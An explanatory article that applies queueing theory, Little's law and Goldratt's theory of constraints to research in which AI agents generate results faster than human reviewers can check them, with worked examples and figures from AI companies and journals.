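# Queueing and theory-of-constraints models of research bottlenecked on human review

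## Research as a production line: the basic quantities

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. The theory of constraints is a method of factory management based on the idea that the slowest step of a process sets the output of the whole. Both fit research reasonably well if one treats it as a production line, where questions enter, pass through several stages and leave as results that other people can rely on. Researchers have lately turned to these models because AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now produce experiments, code, proofs and papers faster than people can check them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or about one every 2.3 hours, which is less time than a conscientious referee can spend on a single paper.

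The most important measure of a research production line is how many checked, accepted results it produces. That number can stay almost flat while the number of generated results rises sharply. Researchers can use the models to calculate how much accepted output will grow and how long each result will wait.

### The stages, and what counts as review

Kong and colleagues divide research into eight stages, from idea generation to publicity. Four broader stages are enough for counting work: somebody chooses a question, a person or an agent generates a result, a person reviews it, and other people use it. A *result* here is one unit of output that needs a review decision, such as an experiment report, a code change, a proof or a paper.

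The production line has loops, because a reviewer's objection can send a paper back for more experiments. Kong and colleagues warn that early errors can grow as later stages build on them. *Rework* is further work on a result that reviewers sent back, that its makers resubmitted, or that turned out faulty after acceptance. An *escaped error* is an error that review missed and that shows up later.

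*Review* is the work an accountable person does to decide whether others can rely on a result, merge it or publish it. A test suite or a second model's opinion may shorten this work, but a person must still answer for the decision. The Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents from adding the tag that certifies a contribution's legal origin, and it requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that the preprint server arXiv also holds human authors responsible and rejects AI systems as authors.

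The reviewer's job depends on the kind of result. For an experiment, the reviewer decides whether the experiment that ran is the one the report describes, and whether the numbers support the conclusion. A run without errors proves little, because generated code can execute while implementing the wrong algorithm, one of the failures that Kong and colleagues list. For a code change, the reviewer reads the proposed edit (a "pull request" on most platforms) and decides whether it does what it should and whether the project can maintain it.

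Proofs are unusual because a machine can do most of the checking. According to the website of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, humans direct the Tau Ceti project, AI contributors write and review the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. The human reviewer still has to confirm that the machine checked the right statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports on a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, to Lean's shared library. A reviewer of a formal proof of the hypothesis must check that it proves this statement, or an equivalent one, without extra assumptions, which can be much less work than reading the proof.

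A paper is the most open-ended item to review. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, an economic model of peer review, treats review as the step that turns a private claim into public, certified knowledge. He separates the *depth* of a review, or how intensely the reviewer scrutinises the work, from the reviewer time it takes. A broad paper may take more hours than a narrow one even if the reviewer examines it less deeply. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis or recover every source, so whatever the authors left unchecked passes to people who are worse placed to check it.

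### Throughput, work in progress, utilisation, constraint

*Throughput* is the number of results that leave a stage, or the whole line, per week. *Work in progress* (WIP) is the number of results that have been started but not yet accepted or rejected, including those waiting. WIP is easy to overlook in research because it takes up no physical space. Begeman (2026), in *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero*, argues that an unreviewed code change is still inventory because it ages, diverges from the code around it and blocks whatever depends on it.

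*Review capacity* is the reviewer hours available per week divided by the hours one review takes at the required depth. Only the hours of people who can actually do the reviewing count. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model AI drafts and human checking as a queue in *Queue & AI*, and they insist on counting the capacity of this scarce layer (senior reviewers, specialists) instead of headcount or total labour. Begeman adds that even a senior engineer has only a handful of hours a week left for reviewing after their own work. Halving the hours per review doubles a group's calculated capacity, but the group is then doing a different kind of review.

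*Utilisation* is the work arriving at a stage as a share of what the stage can do:

utilisation = (results arriving per week × hours per review) ÷ reviewer hours per week

Bartolucci and Vivo also use this ratio. The queue settles around an average length only while the ratio is below 100%; otherwise, the queue and the waits grow without bound.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines nearly the same quantity for scientific publishing. Its "verification pressure" is the rate of new claims times the work needed to get decisive evidence for each claim, divided by the community's capacity to process evidence, which includes replications and proof checking. The two models differ when this ratio exceeds one. In the queueing model, everything is eventually reviewed but waits keep growing, whereas in the peer-review model, checking becomes selective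 and some claims go through unverified. Real groups probably experience both growing waits and selective checking.

The *constraint*, or bottleneck, is the stage whose capacity sets the throughput of the whole line. Useful output depends on both throughput and the *acceptance share*, the fraction of reviewed results that reviewers accept.

### An example group

All the worked examples use an invented research group. It has four reviewers who each give 10 hours a week, and a review at the required depth takes 2 hours, so the group can review 20 results a week. Before it used agents, the group produced 16 results a week, and each took 8 human hours to generate and 2 to review. Agents then raise generation to 60 results a week. Reviewers accept 40% of the results they review, both before and after the group starts using agents.

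| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Results generated per week | 16 | 60 |
| Reviewer hours needed per week | 32 | 120 |
| Reviewer hours available per week | 40 | 40 |
| Utilisation of review | 80% | 300% |
| Results reviewed per week | 16 | 20 |
| Results accepted per week | 6.4 | 8 |

Generation has risen 3.75-fold, while accepted output has risen by a quarter. That extra output comes entirely from 8 reviewer hours a week that used to be slack. Now that those hours are in use, generating more results adds nothing to accepted output. The group could spread its 40 reviewer hours over all 60 results, but each would then get 40 minutes instead of the two hours that the figure of 20 a week assumes. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* gives the general rule: with k times as many manuscripts and the same reviewers, the checking time per manuscript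 falls roughly to 1/k.

The example assumes that the agents' results take no longer to review than human ones, and that the same share of them is good enough to accept. Both assumptions favor the agents, and neither is obviously true.

### Little's law

WIP, throughput and waiting time are not independent of one another. Little's law connects them:

average WIP = throughput × average time in the system

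or L = λW in the usual notation. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a student who receives 50 e-mails a day that need an answer and has 150 unanswered ones in her inbox on average. Her average reply therefore takes 150 ÷ 50 = 3 days, and nobody had to time a single message to find that out. The same works for research. Suppose the example group, in the days before agents, had counted its unfinished results every Friday and found 32 on average. At 16 a week, a result would have taken two weeks from start to decision.

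The proof of Little's law considers a period of T weeks that begins and ends with the line empty. If N results pass through and spend a total time A in the line, average WIP is A/T, throughput is N/T and average time per result is A/N, so average WIP equals throughput times average time per result. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains the law by the physical fact that an item counted in a queue is accumulating waiting time at the same moment. The proof holds regardless of how many reviewers there are, how much reviews vary in length or in what order people take the results.

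Most research groups always have work in progress (WIP), so Little's law applies to them only under certain conditions. According to Little and Graves, everything that enters must eventually leave, the amount of WIP must be about the same at the start and end of the period, and its average age must be neither rising nor falling.

The last condition is the easiest to miss. They illustrate it with a doll shop that keeps 100 dolls in stock and sells two a week, which seems to mean that a doll spends 50 weeks on the shelf. But one new doll in ten arrives with a mauve hat, and customers hardly ever buy those. The mauve-hatted dolls pile up at about ten a year, while the others spend less and less time on the shelf. After five years half the stock has mauve hats, and 50 weeks is wrong for both kinds. The same thing can easily happen in a review queue. If reviewers keep picking the short, pleasant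 results and putting off the ninety-page proof, total WIP looks steady while part of it gets older. A group that uses the law should also check the age of its oldest items.

The conditions fail for the example group with agents, since 60 results arrive each week and 20 leave. Little proves a version that is exact over any finite period, even if some results are still in the system at the start and end, but its W counts only the time that results spent inside the period. This version therefore measures the past correctly but does not predict when a result submitted today will get a decision.

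### Where the ideas come from

Philip Morse published L = λW, now known as Little's law, in a 1958 textbook. He proved it for one type of queue and challenged readers to find a case where it fails. Little published a general proof in 1961. That same year, John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait in a busy queue, which later analysts use to work out how waits grow with utilisation.

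Computer designers faced a similar problem. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were data-management "housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed to him to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. The *Amdahl ceiling* is the largest possible overall speedup when one part of the work does not get faster. The argument applies almost unchanged to research, with human review in place of housekeeping.

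Eliyahu Goldratt popularized the idea of bottlenecks among managers with *The Goal* (1984), a novel set in a factory. Donald Reinertsen's *The Principles of Product Development Flow* (2009) then applied queueing theory to the design of new products. In his 2011 talk *Understanding the Magic of Lean Product Development*, Reinertsen contrasted the repetitive, low-variability tasks of a factory with the non-repetitive, highly variable tasks of development. He mocked the direct copying of factory rules by describing an emergency room that treats patients strictly in order of arrival and stops admitting them at a preset limit. Research is surely at the highly variable end of that range, so particular factory practices may not suit it, although the arithmetic of queues still applies.

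Software engineers were early to apply these ideas to AI because their review queues filled up early. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) usually start by noting that review capacity grows with the number of reviewers, while AI multiplies the output of each developer. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Goldratt and argues that speeding up the writing and testing of code, which make up roughly 25–35% of software development, does not raise output if review and approval stay as they were.

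### Goldratt's five steps

Goldratt's procedure for improving a line has five steps. According to *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)* (Youngman, 2009), they were only implicit in the first editions of *The Goal*, and Goldratt spelled them out in texts from 1990 and in later editions of the novel. The example group would apply them as follows.

1. Identify the constraint. Here it is review, at 20 results a week against 60 generated.
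2. Exploit it, which Kettering University's *5 Steps to Understanding and Applying the Theory of Constraints* explains as getting as much as possible out of the constraint before paying for expensive changes. Two reviewer hours that go to a result which fails its own tests cost the whole line one review, or 0.4 accepted results on average.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision. The agents should generate what reviewers can use, at the pace they can use it, for instance under a *WIP limit*, a rule that nobody may start or submit a new result while a set number are unfinished. This is hard to accept, because it leaves cheap agents idle on purpose.
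4. Elevate the constraint, that is, add capacity. A fifth reviewer on the same terms would bring 5 more reviews a week and 2 more accepted results.
5. If the constraint has moved, go back to the first step, and do not let inertia become the new constraint. If the group somehow tripled its review capacity to 60 a week, the next limit might be the supply of questions worth asking, and rules that it wrote to protect reviewers' time could start to hold it back.

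Managers with a full review queue tend to start with Goldratt's fourth step, adding capacity at the bottleneck. Goldratt puts cheaper measures before it, and all of these measures depend on having identified the bottleneck correctly.

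## How to find out whether review is the constraint

A pile of unreviewed results does not prove that review is the constraint. The reviewers may be waiting for a machine to rerun an experiment, or the pile may be left over from one busy fortnight and already shrinking. If the example group had wrongly blamed review and hired a fifth reviewer before it used agents, it would have gained nothing, because its reviewers already had time to spare. To find out, a group can keep a log for some weeks and check whether the queue before review keeps growing, whether later stages run short of work, and whether an extra hour of review raises final output when an extra hour of generation does not.

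### What to log

For each result, the log should record when it reached and left each stage and how many hours people worked on it there. The remaining time at that stage is waiting. Agent hours should go in a separate column, because an hour of a program's running time is hardly comparable to an hour of a senior reviewer's attention.

Code-hosting platforms already record when somebody opened a change, commented on it and merged it, and journals keep submission and decision dates. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, takes contributions as public pull requests, so even an outsider can count how many arrive and leave each week. Hours worked are harder to get. Reviewers may have spent only twenty minutes on a change that stayed open for nine days, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell whether they were overloaded or busy elsewhere. It is probably enough for reviewers to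 note their time on one result in five.

How the log records results can change the diagnosis. A result should count as arriving at review when its author declares it ready, because otherwise the author's own checking looks like reviewer delay. A result resubmitted after revision is a new arrival, but the log should mark it as a return. The log should also record withdrawals separately from completed reviews, so that reviewers don't appear to have sped up when the queue shrinks because authors gave up.

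### The queue test

The simplest test is to subtract the number of results that leave review each week from the number that arrive. In the example group with agents, 60 arrive and 20 leave, so the queue grows by 40 results a week, or 160 over four weeks.

When results arrive only slightly faster than reviewers finish them, it can take months to tell that the queue is growing. Suppose 22 results arrive in an average week and reviewers finish 20. If results arrive independently of one another, weekly arrivals typically vary by about √22, or 4.7, in either direction. After n weeks, the steady excess has added 2n results to the queue, while chance has typically added or removed about 4.7√n. The excess takes about 22 weeks to reach twice the chance variation, so a group that looks at its queue for one month could easily conclude that review is keeping up.

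Review can also be the constraint when the queue is stable. A WIP limit keeps the queue at a fixed length however scarce reviewers are. Authors who know that review takes a month may stop submitting, and reviewers who skim can keep up with almost any number of submissions. Skimming shows up in the log as a drop in hours per review.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a queue for review means reviewers are short of time. If the example group's reviewers logged only 25 of their 40 hours while the queue grew, something else would be holding them up. They might, for example, have to wait for computer time to reproduce each experiment before judging it. Adding reviewers would then lengthen the wait for the computers.

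### The starvation test

In a factory, the machine after the bottleneck often stands idle. In research, the next stage is whoever builds on the result, such as the engineer who scales up a promising experiment or the mathematician who needs a lemma. The time an accepted result waits before somebody uses it shows whether this stage is short of work. If people take up each result the same day and ask for more, the constraint is upstream, in review or an earlier stage. If accepted results wait for weeks, faster review will only increase the number waiting to be used.

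Computer security offers an example of a constraint that comes after review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how its AI model Claude is changing the company's research, describes a project in which one version of Claude found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. The company says the bottleneck in cyber defence has already moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Confirming the findings faster would have given the same maintainers a longer list of vulnerabilities to patch.

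Starvation alone does not identify which earlier stage is causing it. People who relied on the example group were probably short of results even before the agents came, when they got 6.4 a week and generation was the limit. Review is the most likely constraint when the queue in front of it is growing and the people after it are waiting.

### The extra-hour test

The definition of a constraint suggests a more direct test, which is to change the capacity of one stage slightly and see whether the output of the whole line changes. One extra human hour a week would have the following effects for the example group.

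| Where the extra hour goes | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | +0.05 accepted results | 0 |
| Review | 0 | +0.2 accepted results |

Before agents, each result took eight hours to generate, and reviewers had time to look at every result and accepted 40% of them. With agents, the constraint moved from generation to review, which takes two hours per result. Nothing about the reviewers changed.

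In practice a group would try this with more than an hour. Suppose one reviewer gives 5 extra hours a week for four weeks. The group then completes 90 reviews instead of 80 and should accept 36 results instead of 32. But chance alone moves the number of acceptances over four weeks by about 4 in either direction, which could easily hide this gain. Counting review decisions is better because the rise from 80 to 90 is plain, provided the group also checks that the acceptance share and the hours per review have not changed.

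Instead of adding a reviewer, the group could switch off half its agents for a month, which costs less and cuts generation from 60 results a week to 30. If accepted output stays at about 8 a week, the other 30 results were adding nothing to it. Many managers will find this experiment harder to approve than an extra reviewer.

Either experiment can mislead if the same people direct the agents and review their work. An extra hour of review may then mean an hour less spent writing instructions for the agents, so the experiment changes two stages at once. The scarce resource in such a group is those people's attention, and moving it from one task to the other may not help.

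### Figures from inside AI companies

AI companies publish a good deal about how much their researchers use agents, but much less about how long the agents' results wait for review. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives a mid-August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in the company's research organisation. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the newer figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

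An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent-workdays for each eight-hour human day equal 24.8 agent-hours, including the hours of subagents, which are agents launched by other agents. By the same arithmetic, 5.7 agent-workdays equal 45.6 agent-hours. Agent-hours measure activity, so four agents that try the same fix in parallel log four times the hours of one agent, even if the researcher keeps only one attempt.

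Success rates are closer to what a log of the line should record. According to The Rundown AI, in October agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. About two in three of the longer tasks still failed or needed a person in October. OpenAI had reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Those interventions take time from people who might otherwise review, but a log that starts when a result is submitted will miss them because they happen during generation.

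In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it counts lines and ignores quality. The increase is still hard to reconcile with a simple model of fixed review capacity, because merged code has already passed whatever review the company requires. Part of the explanation may be that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

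Anthropic nevertheless reports that human code review has become "a new bottleneck" as more code moves around the organisation. Both statements can be true if reviewers pass far more code than in 2024 but still less than engineers and agents submit. The company does not give a queue length or waiting time, so outsiders cannot apply the queue test.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) has the only published figure on waiting. It quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. That could happen because people are overloaded or because they are busy elsewhere, so the figure doesn't prove that people are the constraint. Suppose an engineer runs five sessions at once, and each works for 10 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of her attention. She gets to each session every 50 minutes, so each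 one is waiting on her 80% of the time even though she never stops working. If a colleague's only session runs for 10 minutes and then waits 40 minutes while he is in a meeting, it is also idle 80% of the time. Human input can also mean something other than review, such as answering a question or assigning the next task.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. On the first measure, The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A rise in this share would tend to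 give reviewers more work, but it wouldn't show whether review is the constraint, because the share could rise with a long review queue or with none.

Outsiders have trouble supplying the missing information. The independent evaluator METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data when it estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's research. But METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

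### Scientists and journals

Outside the AI companies, a good deal of checking happens before submission, so a journal that measures review time from submission doesn't count it. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. On average, after about a third of their requests, they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. Two of the three authors work at OpenAI and the third is a paid contractor there. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues that Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

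Journals are seeing a steep rise in arrivals, and Achim collects the figures. Elsevier received 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%. Springer Nature reported growth of more than 30%, to 3.1 million. Submissions to arXiv, which screens papers but does not peer-review them, rose by 14.3%, from 248,823 to 284,486. For comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

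These counts stop at the end of 2025, before the strongest current agents existed. They also count some papers twice, because authors often submit a rejected paper to another publisher. That makes them a poor measure of new research but a reasonable measure of reviewing load, since a resubmitted paper usually needs reviewers again.

Silverchair, which operates a large submission system, tracked review invitations over eight years. Between 2018 and 2024, the number of invitations more than doubled, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% to 22%. If editors sent 100 invitations in 2018, 43 people said yes. If they sent just over 200 in 2024, at least 44 did. The number of accepted invitations therefore did not fall and may have risen, although people often cite the lower acceptance rate as a collapse in willingness to review. Editors did have to send about twice as many invitations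 for each acceptance. As Achim points out, total capacity depends on how many reviewers there are to ask as well as on how they respond to individual requests.

AI cannot be the whole cause either. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review had already dropped from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Journals have more papers to review and a harder time finding reviewers, which mostly satisfies the queue test. The starvation test gives less support to the idea that review is the constraint, because few scientists complain that they have run out of papers to read. They may well be short of papers they can trust, but the publishers' figures do not measure that. An extra hour of refereeing would surely produce more decisions, but readers have their own backlog, so it might not produce more knowledge that somebody uses.

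### When something else limits the line

Compute, the processor time available for training and testing models, is the most likely constraint on AI research other than review. OpenAI calls it "another gating factor for progress" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The company also warns that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as its figures on agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but agents may not account for all of the increase, because the company's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025.

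OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to an extra-hour test on compute in August, when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to use the freed processors almost immediately, as one would expect if experiments were queueing for compute. Busy processors do not guarantee useful results, though, and some of the replacement experiments may have joined a queue for human judgment when they finished.

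Choosing what to work on may also be the constraint. Anthropic says that its employees' work with Claude has produced far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue. It tested Claude's research judgment on 129 moments from real sessions, which it selected because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step, and by April 2026 the best model won 64% of the time. On 127 other moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good direction still depends on a few experienced people, reviewing results faster will not improve the questions the agents work on.

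In software, the constraint can be requirements or deployment rather than review. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses estimates by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold while the number of releases on GitHub grew far less. Something between writing and release holds back most of the increase. Review is an obvious candidate, but teams may not have decided what the next version should do, or customers may not want new versions more often. Some programs may also have become longer without doing much more.

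Constraints can disappear without much notice, so a group that identified its bottleneck in January may be working on the wrong one by summer. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Part of the disagreement over review comes from how people define it. Anthropic lists deciding "which results to trust" as a matter of research taste, along with choosing problems and recognising dead ends. If all of that counts as review, review is the constraint almost everywhere that agents are cheap. If review means only the decision on a particular code change or paper, the case that it is the constraint is fairly good for code at Anthropic, weaker for journals, and weaker still for AI research as a whole, where compute is at least as plausible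 as the constraint. The definition matters in practice because more code reviewers will not help a laboratory where everything waits for one senior scientist to decide what to try next.

### Where the factory picture misfits research

Unlike identical gearboxes from a factory, research results differ so much in value that a count of them can be nearly meaningless. Suppose that one of the example group's 60 weekly results is worth fifty ordinary ones. Reviewers who pick 20 at random will pick that one in one week out of three, while reviewers who can recognise it at a glance will pick it every week. Both groups have the same throughput, and if they accept the same share of what they review, they also accept the same number of results.

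This weakens the extra-hour test. The table above shows an extra hour of generation as worth nothing once review is full, which holds only when reviewers choose more or less blindly or when the extra results are no better than the ones they already have. If reviewers can tell with little effort which results are promising, generating 120 results instead of 60 would give them two of the valuable ones each week instead of one. They would still accept 8 a week, but those 8 would be worth more.

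Rework can also hide an overload if the log leaves out returned results. The example group's figures assume that authors drop rejected results. If authors instead reworked every rejected result until reviewers accepted it, with a 40% chance of acceptance at each review, each result would need 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 reviews on average. Before the group adopted agents, its 16 new results a week would then have required 80 reviewer hours, with only 40 available. Utilisation would have been 200%, but a log without returns would have put it at 80%.

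Some rework begins after release. OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Rework can spread further in mathematics than it usually does in a factory, because a faulty lemma can spoil every proof that uses it. The log therefore needs a way to reopen a released result and any work built on it.

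Finally, reviewers learn from reviewing. A researcher who spends two hours on a colleague's experiment learns more about the method and what to try next. The line model counts those two hours only as time used, so any change that shortens them looks like a gain in capacity. But if the same people choose the research questions, shorter reviews may leave them less prepared to choose well. Anthropic published a remark from one employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". A log of arrivals and completions would not show this loss of understanding. A group that shortens its reviews could check for it by asking reviewers, a week later, to explain how a result they accepted works.

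## How waiting time rises as reviewers near full load

Before it used agents, the example group received 16 results a week and could review 20, but some results would still have had to wait. No result would wait if results arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly two hours, but real arrivals are uneven, and reviewers cannot save idle hours for a busy week. Suppose 24 results arrive one week and 8 the next, an average of 16. Four results remain at the end of the first week. In the second week the reviewers clear all 12 and have time for eight more, but the four left over from the first week have already waited.

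Busy weeks are common. If results arrive independently at an average of 16 a week, more than 20 arrive in about one week in eight. At an average of 19, this happens in more than one week in three.

### The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula

Felix Pollaczek published a formula for the average wait in 1930, and Aleksandr Khinchin restated it in terms of probability two years later. It applies to a single server, meaning one person or machine that handles one item at a time, and to items that arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate:

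W_q = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c_s²)/2 × E[S]

W_q is the average time between a result's arrival and the start of its review. The first factor is the load, where ρ (rho) is utilisation as a fraction. The second is variability, where c_s² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. It is zero if all reviews take equally long. E[S] is the mean review time.

*The M/G/1 system*, a chapter on production queues, derives the formula by adding the two parts of a new result's average wait. The result first waits for any review in progress to finish. A review is in progress with probability ρ and, if so, has an average time R left, so this part adds ρR. The result then waits for every result ahead of it in the queue. By Little's law, the average number ahead is the arrival rate times W_q. Each takes E[S] on average to review, and the arrival rate times E[S] is ρ, so this part adds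 ρW_q. The total is W_q = ρR + ρW_q, which gives W_q = ρR/(1 − ρ).

R is usually longer than half the average review time, because a result is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. Suppose half of all reviews take one hour and half take three. The average is two hours, but three-quarters of reviewing time goes to the three-hour reviews. The review in progress when a new result arrives therefore lasts 2.5 hours on average, with 1.25 hours left rather than one. In general, R = (1 + c_s²)/2 × E[S].

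### The utilisation curve

The simplest way to apply the formula to the example group is to treat its four reviewers as one pooled server that finishes 20 results a week, so E[S] is 0.05 weeks. Such calculations commonly assume that review times are exponentially distributed. With a mean of two hours, about 39% of reviews would then take less than an hour and 5% would take more than six. For exponential times c_s² is 1, so the variability factor is also 1 and the average wait is 0.05 × ρ/(1 − ρ) weeks.

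| Utilisation | Results arriving per week | Average wait before review | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.05 weeks | 0.5 |
| 80% | 16 | 0.2 weeks | 3.2 |
| 90% | 18 | 0.45 weeks | 8.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.95 weeks | 18 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 4.95 weeks | 98 |

Increasing the number of results arriving each week from 16 to 19 makes the wait almost five times as long. A further increase to 19.8 multiplies the wait by five again. Near full load, halving the spare capacity roughly doubles the wait.

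Trying to keep every reviewer fully occupied therefore increases delay. At 95% utilisation the group reviews three more results a week than at 80%. It accepts 40% of what it reviews, so it gains 1.2 accepted results a week, but each result waits most of a week instead of a day. The extra output may justify the delay for papers that nobody needs urgently, but it doesn't for experiments whose outcome determines what the agents should run next.

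Waits also depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly two hours, all the waits in the table would halve. If c_s² were 3 instead of 1, they would double, and the wait at 80% utilisation would be as long as it is at 89% when c_s² is 1.

These are long-run averages, and near full load the queue takes a very long time to settle to them. At 99% utilisation the group has spare capacity for only 0.2 results a week, while chance typically moves the queue by about √(40n) results over n weeks. The spare capacity therefore takes about 1,000 weeks, or 19 years, to outweigh chance. No group's arrival rate stays fixed that long, so the five-week average is better read as a warning than as a forecast. At 80% utilisation the same calculation gives a little over two weeks, and the average is a reasonable guide to actual waits.

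### Irregular arrivals

Agents may well deliver results less evenly than people do, for example when a set of overnight experiments finishes together. Kingman's approximation allows for this by adding a measure of how irregular the arrivals are:

W_q ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × E[S]

Here c_a² is the variance of the gaps between arrivals divided by the square of the average gap. It is zero for perfectly regular arrivals and 1 for independent ones. When it is 1, the approximation reduces to the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. If c_a² were 4, the example group's average wait at 80% utilisation would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 weeks. The approximation becomes exact only as utilisation approaches 100%, although Bartolucci and Vivo describe it as reasonably accurate at moderate loads.

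Waits can be even longer when results arrive in batches. *The M/G/1 system* also gives an exact formula for this case. If the example group received its 16 results a week in batches of eight, with an average of two batches a week arriving at unpredictable times, the average wait would be 1.08 weeks. That is more than five times as long as before, even though the reviewers would be no busier.

Some results wait much longer than the average. Kingman (1962) proved in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic* that, under certain conditions, waits near full load follow an exponential distribution. About one result in twenty then waits more than three times the average, or over 15 weeks at 99% utilisation.

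### What pooling the reviewers distorts

A reviewer who gives 10 hours a week needs 0.2 weeks to finish a two-hour review, while a single pooled server four times as fast needs 0.05. But with four reviewers, a new result can start at once if any of them is free. The formula for four parallel reviewers with exponential review times gives average waits of 0.15 weeks at 80% utilisation, 0.89 at 95% and 4.9 at 99%. The pooled model overstates the wait by about a third at 80% and hardly at all near full load, but it understates the time to a decision. At 80%, wait and review together take 0.35 weeks with four reviewers and 0.25 with the pooled server.

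Pooling does not affect whether the queue is stable. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), which concerns AI systems that pass uncertain cases to people, models the experts as separate parallel servers. The condition for stability is still that cases arrive more slowly than the experts can handle them together.

The assumption that any reviewer can judge any result is a bigger problem. If each of the four reviewers covers a different field and receives a quarter of the results, the group has four separate queues. The average wait at 80% utilisation is then 0.8 weeks, because a result may wait for its specialist while the other three are idle. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) describe the advantage of a pooled queue as well established when the servers and jobs are identical and the jobs make no decisions of their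 own.

People may also work differently when they have their own queue. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* compared a shared queue with separate patient lists for each physician, using 2007–2010 data from a hospital emergency department. With separate lists, waits were 9% shorter and stays were 17% shorter. For an average patient of medium severity, the wait was four minutes shorter and the stay was 39 minutes shorter, so most of the gain came after the wait. Interviews suggested that physicians took more responsibility for patients who were clearly theirs and moved them along more actively. A reviewer with a personal list might likewise chase an author for missing data sooner. The formulas don't capture this effect because review speed is an input to them.

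### Bartolucci and Vivo's model

Bartolucci and Vivo apply the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to a team that can either do a task by hand or check an AI draft of it. Tasks arrive at an average rate λ, and the team supplies C hours of human attention per calendar hour. Doing a task by hand takes τ_H hours on average, and the squared variation of that time is c_H², defined in the same way as c_s².

On the AI-assisted route, the draft costs almost no human time and a reviewer spends r hours checking it. The probability that an error gets past the reviewer is

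p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the probability with no review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review removes, and κ (kappa) measures the reviewer's skill. The early minutes of a review therefore catch the most errors. An escaped error returns to the same team as rework, which takes μ_R hours on average. The average human time per AI-assisted task is

τ_A = r + p(r) × μ_R

In the main example, C is 1. A task done by hand takes 1.00 hour on average, with a squared variation of 0.10. With AI, review takes half an hour and an error escapes in 15% of tasks. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the squared variation rises to 1.25.

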